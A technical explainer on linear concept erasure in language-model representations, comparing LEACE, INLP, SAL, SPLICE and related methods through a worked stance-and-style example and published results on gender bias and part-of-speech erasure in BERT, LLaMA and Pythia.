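Here μ is the mean representation and W is a whitening matrix, which changes the coordinates so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened representations have covariance with the labels, and W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, reverses the whitening. The calculation amounts to four steps:

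1. Centre the data by subtracting μ.
2. Whiten it.
3. Remove the directions that have covariance with the labels, by orthogonal projection.
4. Unwhiten the result and add μ back.

In the example the mean is already zero. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals n, which has variance 3 and is uncorrelated with x₂, so (x₁ − x₂)/√3 and x₂ are whitened coordinates. Of these two, only x₂ covaries with style, so the projection sets it to zero. Unwhitening then gives (x₁ − x₂, 0) = (n, 0).

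For instance, a formal essay with n = 2 starts at (3, 1). Whitening moves it to (1.15, 1), the projection then moves it to (1.15, 0), and unwhitening moves it to (2, 0). Every formal essay moves by (−1, −1) and every casual one by (1, 1), so the mean squared change is 2. Other whitening matrices give the same eraser, because they differ only by a rotation or reflection that unwhitening undoes.

### Why the best eraser is oblique

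For a given range, an orthogonal projection makes the smallest edit, because it takes each point to the nearest point in that range. But we can also choose the range here, and a projection onto a different range may make a smaller edit.

In the example, we can write any representation as t × (1, 1) + n × (1, 0). A linear eraser must send (1, 1) to zero, so its output depends only on where it sends (1, 0). If it sends (1, 0) to (a, b), the output is (an, bn) and the mean squared change is

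2 + 3(1 − a)² + 3b².

The 2 comes from removing t from both coordinates and is unavoidable. The rest comes from changing the noise, and it is zero only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is the LEACE solution. The orthogonal projection has a = 1/2 and b = −1/2, which adds 1.5.

| Method | Result | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, with least-squares predictors | (0, 0) | 5 |
| RLACE for regression, mean projection, SAL | (n/2, −n/2) | 3.5 |
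| LEACE | (n, 0) | 2 |

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, which we can rotate so that only some of them covary with the labels. The eraser has to drop the ones that do. The rest are uncorrelated with the dropped ones, so changing their weights could only add to the error, and the best choice is to keep those weights. This holds for each original coordinate separately, so the solution is the same however much the error in each coordinate matters to us.

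LEACE whitens the data before projecting, but many researchers remove a concept by orthogonal projection without this step. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent if the mean is zero and the coordinates are uncorrelated with a variance of 1. The coordinates in the example are correlated, so orthogonal projection changes the data more than LEACE does.

### What the kernel forces and the range leaves open

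An eraser's kernel determines which information is lost, and its range determines where the remaining information ends up. In the example, LEACE and the orthogonal projection have the same kernel, so a new linear probe with no penalty on its weights could read n equally well from (n, 0) or (n/2, −n/2). The range matters more to parts of a model that learned to use the original coordinates, since LEACE leaves n in its original coordinate. Holstege and colleagues instead choose the range to keep the covariance with a target.

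The choice of range cannot restore what the kernel removes. In the thousand essays, if the two coordinates are the exact stance and style codes, their covariances with style are 0.8 and 1. Every linear eraser of style must therefore remove the direction (0.8, 1), which is partly stance. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to avoid this loss by first transforming the representations so that the unwanted concept and the task share less information. Adding this step to existing erasers raised accuracy in the worst-off group by about 22 percentage points on average, with similar leakage.

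Even a small covariance with the concept has to be removed, because guardedness requires the covariance to be exactly zero. This matters when style is a set of measurements such as formality, length and tone, because each one can add a direction to the kernel. (LEACE can handle measurements on a continuous scale, but then its guarantee covers only predictors that minimise squared error.) *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the concept is itself a vector with as many numbers as the representation. Every direction then has at least a small covariance with the concept, so the only linear eraser maps every representation to zero.

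Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can make vectors longer. When the LEACE researchers erased a concept at every layer of a model in turn, vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The mixture still erases the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that send the covariances to zero also sends them to zero.

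The edit can be even smaller if the analyst knows the label of every text, including new ones. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes this variant, which shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. The paper warns that the edit can make the concept easier for nonlinear methods to find, because the edit depends on the label. For example, suppose a coordinate contains only whole numbers, and the eraser equalizes the class means by subtracting 0.3 for formal essays and adding 0.3 for casual ones. The digits after the decimal point then reveal the style of every essay.

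### Gender in biographies and parts of speech

*LEACE* reports a test on the same collection of biographies. The researchers took BERT's last-layer vector at a special marker that represents the whole text, erased gender from it, and used logistic regression to predict the person's profession. Among the methods compared, only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about 100 times as long.

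They measured bias with the true-positive-rate gap. For nurses, this is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. They squared the gaps for all professions, averaged them and took the square root to get one number.

| | Accuracy on profession | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
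| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by two points and more than halved the gap, but refitting the classifier reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. The paper is unclear about how the classifier in the middle row was trained. The researchers probably fitted it to the original representations and then applied it to the erased ones.

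The gap can return because guardedness equalises a linear predictor's average score for men and women over the whole collection, not separately among nurses or surgeons. *Null It Out* had already warned of this, and in its tweet and biography experiments each round of INLP trained the gender or dialect classifier on examples from a single class of the main task. An analyst who trains a new stance probe after erasing style is also refitting a classifier, so 0.158 is the more relevant figure.

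A second test compared how many dimensions the methods remove to erase part of speech, a concept with 18 labels such as noun and verb. LEACE removed 17, because the differences between 18 class means span at most 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common label. If a model's behaviour changes after an edit that large, it is hard to attribute the change to the concept.

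### How to check an eraser

Testing an eraser on the data used to compute it proves little. A fully optimised logistic probe gives every text in those data the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

A proper check needs three separate sets of texts. The analyst computes the eraser on one set, trains a new probe on the erased representations of another, and scores the probe on the last. Training the probe on the set used for the eraser would not help, because the probe would learn to output a constant there and score 0.5 on any texts.

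The probe used to check the erasure also has to be newly trained. In the RLACE study, Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to predict profession while an adversary tried to recover gender. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers trained on the same model's representations predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy.

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) compared erasers with a soft filter, which shrinks the directions in which a set of representations varies most without reducing any of them to zero. They instructed three language models to show or avoid seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, and tested whether a probe could tell the two kinds of response apart. In each of five rounds, they used separate sets of 120 examples for the eraser, 40 for the probe and 40 for the final score,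 and kept responses to the same question in the same set. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives averages over all models and traits.

| Edit | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| Soft filter | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE, 1 direction | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| 1 random direction | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 | 0.752 |
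| 20 random directions | 0.891 | 0.927 |

The soft filter made no difference to a refitted probe because it is invertible. If the filter multiplies a coordinate by 0.1, the new probe can multiply its weight on that coordinate by 10 and give every text the same score as before. A probe trained before the edit might well have done worse, so an analyst who tested only that probe could have concluded that the trait was gone. An invertible map has only the zero vector in its kernel, so it cannot erase a concept linearly.

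LEACE did as well with one direction as INLP with 20, but it left the probe well above chance (0.5). With only 120 examples and vectors of more than a thousand numbers, the estimated covariances differ from the true ones, so some of the trait remains in new texts. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when Razdan and Balamurugan tested on instructions with new wording. More labelled texts should bring LEACE closer to its guarantee, but only for texts like those used to compute the eraser.

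## Erasing a style that is correlated with the stance

In the thousand essays, stance and style have a correlation of 0.8. If each essay's representation contains only its stance code s and its style code t, every linear eraser of style has to remove the direction (0.8, 1). That direction is partly stance, so erasing style also changes how well the representation measures stance.

### What remains after erasure

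The representation has two dimensions and the eraser removes one, so one number remains. That number is a weighted sum of s and t that equals zero at (0.8, 1), so it must be s − 0.8t or a multiple of that. Formal essays have an average stance of 0.8 and casual ones −0.8, so 0.8t is the stance we would expect from the style alone. The eraser keeps the difference between the actual stance and the expected one.

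| Group | Essays | s − 0.8t |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, for | 450 | 0.2 |
| Casual, for | 50 | 1.8 |
| Casual, against | 450 | −0.2 |
| Formal, against | 50 | −1.8 |

The formal essays now average (450 × 0.2 − 50 × 1.8) / 500 = 0, and so do the casual ones, so the result linearly guards style. But its correlation with stance has fallen from 1 to 0.6. The covariance of s − 0.8t with s is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the variance of s − 0.8t is also 0.36, so the correlation is 0.36/√0.36 = 0.6. If stance and style have correlation ρ, the correlation with stance after erasure is √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.95 when ρ is 0.3 and 0.31 when ρ is 0.95.

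Every supporter still scores above zero, so with exact codes a cut-off at zero would sort the essays by stance perfectly. However, 900 essays are now only 0.2 from the cut-off, so a little noise would push many of them across it.

If the analyst applies the same eraser to new essays in which stance and style are independent, the variance of s − 0.8t is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, and its standard deviation is 1.28. Its correlation with stance is 1/1.28 = 0.78, and its correlation with style is −0.8/1.28 = −0.62. The score is correlated with style again, this time negatively, because the eraser still subtracts the stance that style predicted in the original essays, even though style doesn't predict stance in the new ones. A formal essay scores 1.6 lower than a casual one that takes the same side.

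If stance and style have a correlation of r in the new essays, the covariance of the erased score with style is r − 0.8, which is zero only when r is 0.8. The guarantee of linear guardedness therefore depends on the mix of essays used to compute the eraser. If the correlation were reversed, with r = −0.8, the erased score would have a correlation of −0.94 with style. Vaccine messages on Reddit and in Japan show opposite patterns, which suggests that such reversals may happen in practice.

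### Why an ordinary probe uses style

Without erasure, a probe trained on stance labels would use only the stance coordinate if the codes were exact. In the earlier example with a noisy stance coordinate, however, the least-squares probe put more weight on style than on stance. To see why, write the noisy coordinate as x₁ = s + e, where e has a variance of 1. The least-squares weights w₁ and w₂ are those that leave the prediction error uncorrelated with both x₁ and t:

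2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0.8

The 2 is the variance of x₁, and the numbers on the right are the covariances of the two coordinates with stance. The second equation gives w₂ = 0.8 − 0.8w₁. Substituting this into the first gives 1.36w₁ = 0.36, so w₁ is 0.26 and w₂ is 0.59.

For noise with variance v, the weights are w₁ = (1 − ρ²)/(v + 1 − ρ²) and w₂ = ρv/(v + 1 − ρ²). The weight on style, w₂, is zero only if the noise or the correlation is zero. More essays from the same mix would not remove it, because these are already the best weights for that mix.

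Erasing style from the noisy representations leaves x₁ − 0.8t. The table compares a probe on this score with the original probe and with a probe on x₁ alone.

| Probe | All 1,000 essays | The 900 whose style matches their side | The 100 whose style does not | New set, 250 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and t | 91% | 99.9% | 11% | 56% |
| x₁ − 0.8t (style erased) | 62% | 58% | 96% | 77% |
| x₁ alone | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

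Erasure raises accuracy on the new set from 56% to 77%, but it replaces one style error with another. The original probe fails on casual supporters and formal opponents, while the erased probe does badly on formal supporters and casual opponents, who make up most of the original collection.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated vectors of 20 numbers, two of which had a correlation of 0.8, and drew a noisy label from each of the two, one as the target and the other as the nuisance. They applied LEACE, retrained a classifier for the target and tested it on data without the correlation. It was about 56% accurate where the two labels matched and 92% accurate where they did not. On the uncorrelated data, a linear regression could also partly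 reconstruct the nuisance number from the vectors after erasure.

### Probes for style pick up stance too

Methods such as INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction, depend on the classifier using only style. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier may also use stance, even when style has its own coordinate and that coordinate alone gives perfect accuracy. The proof applies to classifiers trained to maximize the margin between classes.

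Suppose the essays lie at four points, with stance as the first coordinate and style as the second. Formal supporters are at (1, 0.5), casual opponents at (−1, −0.5), formal opponents at (−1, 2) and casual supporters at (1, −2). The sign of the style coordinate separates formal from casual essays perfectly, but the nearest essays are only 0.5 from the boundary. A classifier with a weight of 0.6 on stance and 0.8 on style also separates them perfectly, and every essay is 1 from its boundary. Training for the widest gap therefore selects the second classifier.

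INLP then projects out (0.6, 0.8), which moves the formal supporters to (0.4, −0.3) and the casual supporters to (1.6, −1.2). Before the erasure, a stance classifier that uses only the first coordinate gave all supporters a score of 1. It now gives formal supporters 0.4 and casual supporters 1.6, so its score depends on style. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can reduce the whole representation to zero.

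They tested the prediction on four tasks, each with a nuisance that they could make more or less correlated with the target:

| Data | Target | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether the second sentence contradicts the first | Negation words such as "no" and "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race |
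| Synthetic text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

For each task, Kumar and colleagues first trained a clean classifier on examples with the same nuisance value, so using the nuisance could not improve its training accuracy. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its input representations. A method that removed only the nuisance should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

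As INLP ran, accuracy on the synthetic text eventually fell to 50%, or chance, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance in every setting except the one with no correlation. On the two Twitter tasks, it dropped below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the two synthetic labels agreed in 80% of cases, accuracy began to fall at the seventh round, and by then changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started.

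Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, in which a network learns the target while a second classifier is trained to recover the nuisance. They measured reliance on the nuisance as the gap in accuracy between the model and a clean classifier on the mismatched examples. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced this reliance but left a substantial amount. It made no significant difference on the Twitter tasks.

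After adversarial training on MultiNLI, a probe predicted the nuisance label correctly about as often as the target and nuisance labels agreed. This result is ambiguous, because a representation that contained only the target would give the same accuracy. In the essays, a perfect stance code predicts style with 90% accuracy, so a probe with that accuracy does not show whether any separate information about style remains.

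### Two goals for an eraser

"Removing style" can mean removing everything that predicts style, as linear guardedness requires, or removing only the part of the representation that records style. In the essays, the first requires an eraser whose kernel contains (0.8, 1), and the second requires one whose kernel contains (0, 1). The second eraser turns (s, t) into (s, 0).

| | Kernel (0.8, 1) | Kernel (0, 1) |
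|---|---|---|
| What remains | s − 0.8t | s |
| Correlation with stance, original essays | 0.6 | 1 |
| Correlation with style, original essays | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with stance, new independent essays | 0.78 | 1 |
| Correlation with style, new independent essays | −0.62 | 0 |

The first goal makes sense when nobody should be able to infer the nuisance, as when an employer wants to hide gender from a system that screens CVs. The second is usually better for measuring stance. Supporters in this collection write more formally, so an accurate measure of stance has to predict style to some extent.

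This also affects how to check an eraser. A fresh style probe should have an AUROC of 0.5 under the first goal, but not under the second. To check the second, an analyst can test whether a probe can predict style among the supporters alone and then among the opponents alone. Stance is constant within each group, so any success at predicting style must come from something else in the representation.

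With exact codes, INLP reaches the second goal in its first round, which removes t. But s still predicts style, so the second round removes s too.

### Independence overall and independence within each stance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a way to choose between these goals. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to style if changing only a text's style would not change the predictor's output. The stance code s meets this definition, but the erased score s − 0.8t does not, since it rises from 0.2 to 1.8 when a supporter rewrites a formal essay casually.

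Nobody can observe both versions of an ordinary essay, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for observable data. The implications depend on how the label and the text are related.

| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Independent of style among texts with the same label |
| The text causes the label, and a common cause links label and style | Independent of style overall |
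| The text causes the label, and the way texts were selected links label and style | Independent of style among texts with the same label |

The second row assumes no selection, and the third assumes no common cause and no real effect of style on the label. Marginal independence means independence overall, and conditional independence means independence among texts with the same label.

If the label is the position a writer held before writing, the first row applies and the analyst should aim for conditional independence. The right aim may be different if the label records whether readers found the essay helpful, because then the text causes the label. A stance label assigned by annotators is harder to classify, because it is meant to record the writer's view, but the annotators inferred it from the text and the style may have influenced them.

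To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with a penalty on the difference between the predictions for two values of the nuisance. The marginal version compares all texts, and the conditional version compares texts with the same label. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews with marks that correlated with the review score. A reviewer forms an opinion before writing the review, so the theory recommends the conditional penalty. With that penalty, switching the marks changed 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty. The marginal penalty could make predictions stable, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

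The wrong penalty can do harm. When a classifier predicted whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, with sentiment as the nuisance, the marginal penalty made it more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples with little loss of overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

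Meeting either condition does not prove invariance. For example, the product s × t from the essays is independent of style overall, yet it changes sign whenever someone rewrites an essay in the other style.

### Estimating the style direction within each stance

The linear version of conditional independence requires formal and casual essays to have the same mean representation within each stance. Among supporters, the formal mean is (1, 1) and the casual mean is (1, −1). The difference, (0, 2), points along style's own direction and is the same among opponents. An analyst can therefore average the two differences and remove the resulting direction. Weighting the essays so that all four groups count equally gives the same direction, because stance and style are then uncorrelated.

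This method needs enough essays whose style does not match their side. If a coordinate has noise with variance v, the difference between the means of 450 formal supporting essays and 50 casual ones has a sampling variance of v × (1/450 + 1/50) = 0.022v. With 250 essays of each kind, it would be 0.008v. The first variance is 2.8 times the second, which matches 1/(1 − ρ²) for ρ = 0.8, so the thousand essays give as precise an estimate as 360 balanced ones would.

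The same formula holds for any ρ. If ρ is 0.98, the collection has only five casual supporters and five formal opponents, and the variance is 25 times that of a balanced collection. If ρ is 1, the collection has neither group, and the stance and style labels are identical. No method, linear or nonlinear, can then determine from the representations and labels alone which differences between the two remaining groups are due to stance. That requires other information, such as rewritten versions of the same essays.

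A precise estimate of the style difference can also be wrong. If supporters who write formally hold more moderate views than those who write casually, the difference between the two groups reflects strength of opinion as well as style. The analyst cannot detect this from two stance labels, and removing the difference would remove part of what the analyst wants to measure.

### Joint subspace estimation

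Holstege, Wouters and colleagues pursue the second goal with another method, joint subspace estimation, which trains a style classifier and a stance classifier together and requires their directions to be at right angles. This makes the style classifier less likely to pick up stance.

The method repeats this in two nested loops to find several directions for each property. It accepts a direction as style only if statistical tests show that the direction predicts style better than chance and better than it predicts stance. INLP does not include the second test, which would stop the method from removing s in the essays.

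The method assumes that the model represents the two properties at right angles. This is true for the essays, where the two properties have separate coordinates. When Holstege, Wouters and colleagues set the angle to 75 degrees in their simulation, the method removed a little of the target property and left a little of the nuisance property, but it still did better than the other methods they tested.

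They also tried it on MultiNLI with a purely stylistic nuisance, two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. The marks agreed with the label 90% of the time in the training data and were uncorrelated with it in the test data. The table gives average accuracies for groups where the target and nuisance labels match and groups where they do not.

| Method | Simulation, matched | Simulation, mismatched | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
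|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86% | 78% | 97% | 52% |
| INLP | 55% | 57% | 55% | 54% |
| LEACE | 56% | 92% | 69% | 91% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 83% | 83% | 91% | 69% |

Joint subspace estimation almost eliminated the difference between the groups in the simulation, but left a large difference on the real text. Its two MultiNLI figures are nearly the same as LEACE's, but swapped. LEACE removed too much, while joint subspace estimation removed too little. Both methods averaged 80% over all four groups.

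The method did much better on photographs of birds, where the nuisance was a land or water background. When the label and background agreed in 90% of the training photographs, its accuracy in the worst group was 88%, compared with 61% for LEACE and 72% without erasure. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues suspect that training BERT on the correlated text makes the two properties overlap in its representations. If so, the difficulty comes from the representations as well as the choice of eraser. They also found that the method works less well with small samples and high correlations, as expected from the variance calculation above.

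### Keeping the covariance with stance

SPLICE, which some later papers call SPLINCE, keeps the first goal and tries to limit the damage. Like LEACE, it makes the smallest possible change to the representations, but subject to two constraints:

P Cov(x, t) = 0 and P Cov(x, s) = Cov(x, s).

The first constraint erases style, and the second keeps every coordinate's covariance with stance unchanged. To find P, SPLICE whitens the data, projects it along the style covariance onto a range that contains the stance covariance, and reverses the whitening.

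In the essays, Cov(x, t) is (0.8, 1) and Cov(x, s) is (1, 0.8). The first constraint leaves only s − 0.8t, as before. Its covariance with stance is 0.36, so SPLICE has to multiply it by 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 to bring the covariance of the first coordinate back to 1. The table compares the result with LEACE and with SAL, the orthogonal projection with the same kernel.

| Method | Result | Mean squared change |
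|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (s − 0.8t) × (1, 0) | 1.64 |
| SAL | (s − 0.8t) × (0.61, −0.49) | 1.78 |
| SPLICE | (s − 0.8t) × (2.78, 2.22) | 4.56 |

All three results contain the same information. SPLICE restores the covariance with stance by making the numbers larger, so the correlation with stance is still 0.6, and the correlation with style on new independent essays is still −0.62. SPLICE also changes the representations more than replacing them all with (0, 0) would, which would give a mean squared change of 2.

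Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove a general version of this. If two projections have the same kernel, an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other. A refitted classifier can absorb that map into its weights, so it makes the same predictions with either projection. The proof assumes a loss with a unique minimum and no regularization (penalty on large weights).

If the classifier is trained with a penalty on large weights, the choice of range can matter. A coordinate with large values can affect the classifier's output through small weights, so the penalty limits the use of directions that SPLICE has enlarged less than it otherwise would. In the two-number example, this would not change which side of the cut-off each essay falls on, because only one direction remains. A real representation has hundreds of other directions the classifier could use, so enlarging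 some of them can change the result.

To test this, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters took 75,000 training biographies from Bias in Bios, half of them of professors, and varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male. They erased gender from BERT's representations, refitted a regularized classifier for "professor" and tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. As the correlation rose, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. It also outperformed them in a test on toxic comments, where the concept to be erased was the comment's language.

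With 90% agreement between gender and profession, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE keeps all of it by design. The corresponding figure for LEACE in the essays is 8%. But the methods no longer differed in accuracy when the researchers made the penalty very weak, as the theorem predicts. They also didn't differ on the full set of 28 professions, where all three gave about 81.5% after refitting. An analyst who erases style and then trains a new stance probe should therefore not expect SPLICE to recover stance that LEACE lost.

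### Using SPLICE inside a language model

SPLICE has a clearer advantage when the rest of the model stays fixed. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters gave three of Meta's Llama language models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to erase the stereotype while keeping the factual information about gender.

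They applied each eraser at the last layer and used regression to estimate how each score affected the odds of "he" over "she". The first number in each table cell is the factor that multiplies the odds when the stereotype score rises by one unit, and the second is the same factor for the factual score. A factor of 1 means no effect. The two scores were uncorrelated in the test prompts.

| Eraser | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
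|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.20 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.87 / 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three erasers removed most of the effect of the stereotype, and SPLICE kept much more of the factual effect than the others. But under SPLICE, the factor for the factual effect rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. When the researchers applied SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor reached 78, about five times its original value. If SPLICE enlarged the remaining signal, as happened in the essays, that would explain these increases.

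The stereotype factors also fell slightly below 1, so professions with a male stereotype became a little less likely to lead to "he". The essay calculation gives a possible reason. If the two scores were positively correlated in the training professions, an eraser fitted to them would overcorrect on test prompts without that correlation.

In another test, the models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three models, mainly on sentences that went against gender stereotypes. It performed worse as the researchers applied it to more layers. They note that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the covariance over making a small edit, and that they have no theory of when this is better.

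### The cost of separating nearly parallel directions

The enlargement is unavoidable for any linear map that meets both of SPLICE's constraints. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) consider a linear map that leaves one unit vector, u, unchanged and sends another, v, to zero. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and v, the map must make some vector at least 1/√(1 − c²) times longer.

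To prove this, we can write u as cv + √(1 − c²)w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The map sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged, so it must send w to u/√(1 − c²), which has length 1/√(1 − c²).

For SPLICE, the two directions are the covariances (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Their cosine is 1.6/1.64 = 0.976, which puts them 13 degrees apart, so the factor is at least 4.6. SPLICE reaches that minimum in this example. It moves a casual supporter from (1, −1) to (5, 4), and it would magnify noise along the stretched direction just as much.

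A weaker requirement doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Samanta and colleagues also prove that if the map lengthens vectors by at most a factor of K, the sum of the error in keeping u and c times what remains of v is at least 1 − K√(1 − c²). For the essays, this lower bound is 0.56 when K = 2.

By contrast, the separate directions of stance and style, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, so an eraser can keep one and remove the other without lengthening any vector. The large distortion from SPLICE in this example comes from the correlation in the collection, which brings the directions of the two covariances closer together, and not from how the representation stores the two properties.

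In other models, the stored directions may overlap. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to compress 16 independent features into four numbers, with two of the features stored in opposite directions along the same line. Applying LEACE to one of these two features reduced the AUROC for detecting it from 0.85 to 0.50, but also more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other, from 0.020 to 0.044. The features were uncorrelated in the data, so the damage came entirely from the shared line.

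Training data can also produce such overlaps. In a further 1,200 runs, the networks learned their own directions. The two features' directions were nearly opposite in 5% of runs when the features occurred independently, and in 48% when the researchers prevented them from occurring together, which also made each feature slightly rarer. These networks are far smaller than a language model, but a model trained on text in which stance and style are linked might likewise store the two along overlapping directions. A balanced set of essays would then give a better estimate of each direction, but the directions would still overlap.

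## Whether the model was using what was removed

Erasure can also serve as an experiment on a model. When Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters erased stereotypes from the Llama models, the odds of "he" over "she" changed, which suggests that the models had been relying on the stereotypes. Experiments like this involve three different claims:

- A probe can decode a property from the representations.
- An eraser has removed the property, so that no new linear probe can decode it.
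- The model relied on the property, so that its output would have been different without it.

The first two claims can be true while the third is false. A model may encode an essay's formality in every layer without using it to produce any output.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a test of the third claim in *Amnesic Probing*. If a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at it. If performance barely changes, the property probably matters little. The experimenter erases the property at one layer, runs the rest of the model on the edited representations, and attributes any change in behaviour to the property. This inference assumes that the erasure is complete, that it removes nothing else that matters, and that the rest of the network can process the edited representations normally.

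The researchers used INLP to erase six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in this test, so its accuracy before erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
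|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing the most common label would (59%), yet erasing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of erasure. Part of speech seemed to matter a great deal, though. When the test hid the word from BERT, erasing part of speech changed its prediction from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

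### What later layers can recover

INLP removes only linear information, here at a single layer, so later layers may recover the property from what is left. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. Erasing it at one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points for the remaining layers. If an early erasure has little effect on the output, the model may have rebuilt the property, so the result is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

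The layer where a probe does best is also a poor guide to where a property matters. *LEACE* reports a repeat of the part-of-speech test on BERT, erasing at one layer at a time. Erasing with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas probes decode part of speech best at earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but that peak is hard to interpret because INLP removed so many more dimensions. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP, but after subtracting the effect of random removal, they too found the peak at layer 11. When they hid the word from BERT, the layers around layer 3 and layer 12 mattered most.

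### Concept scrubbing

To stop later layers from using a property that they have recovered, one can erase it at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing:

1. Fit an eraser to the representations that enter the first layer.
2. Apply it, and run the layer on the scrubbed representations.
3. Fit the next eraser to the output, and continue to the last layer.

The erasers have to be fitted in this order because each edit changes the representations at all later layers. Suppose two coordinates at the second layer each have a covariance of 1 with style. The first copies a linear signal from the layer below, while the second detects a nonlinear pattern, such as the cluster and the ring. An eraser fitted to the unedited model would remove the direction (1, 1). But scrubbing the layer below removes the linear signal, so the covariance becomes (0, 1). Orthogonally projecting out (1, 1) then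 leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so a linear probe could still find style. An eraser fitted after the first edit would remove (0, 1), leaving zero covariance with style.

The researchers removed part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models. They used about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and about the same number to test them. They measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The table shows results for four of the seven models.

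| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

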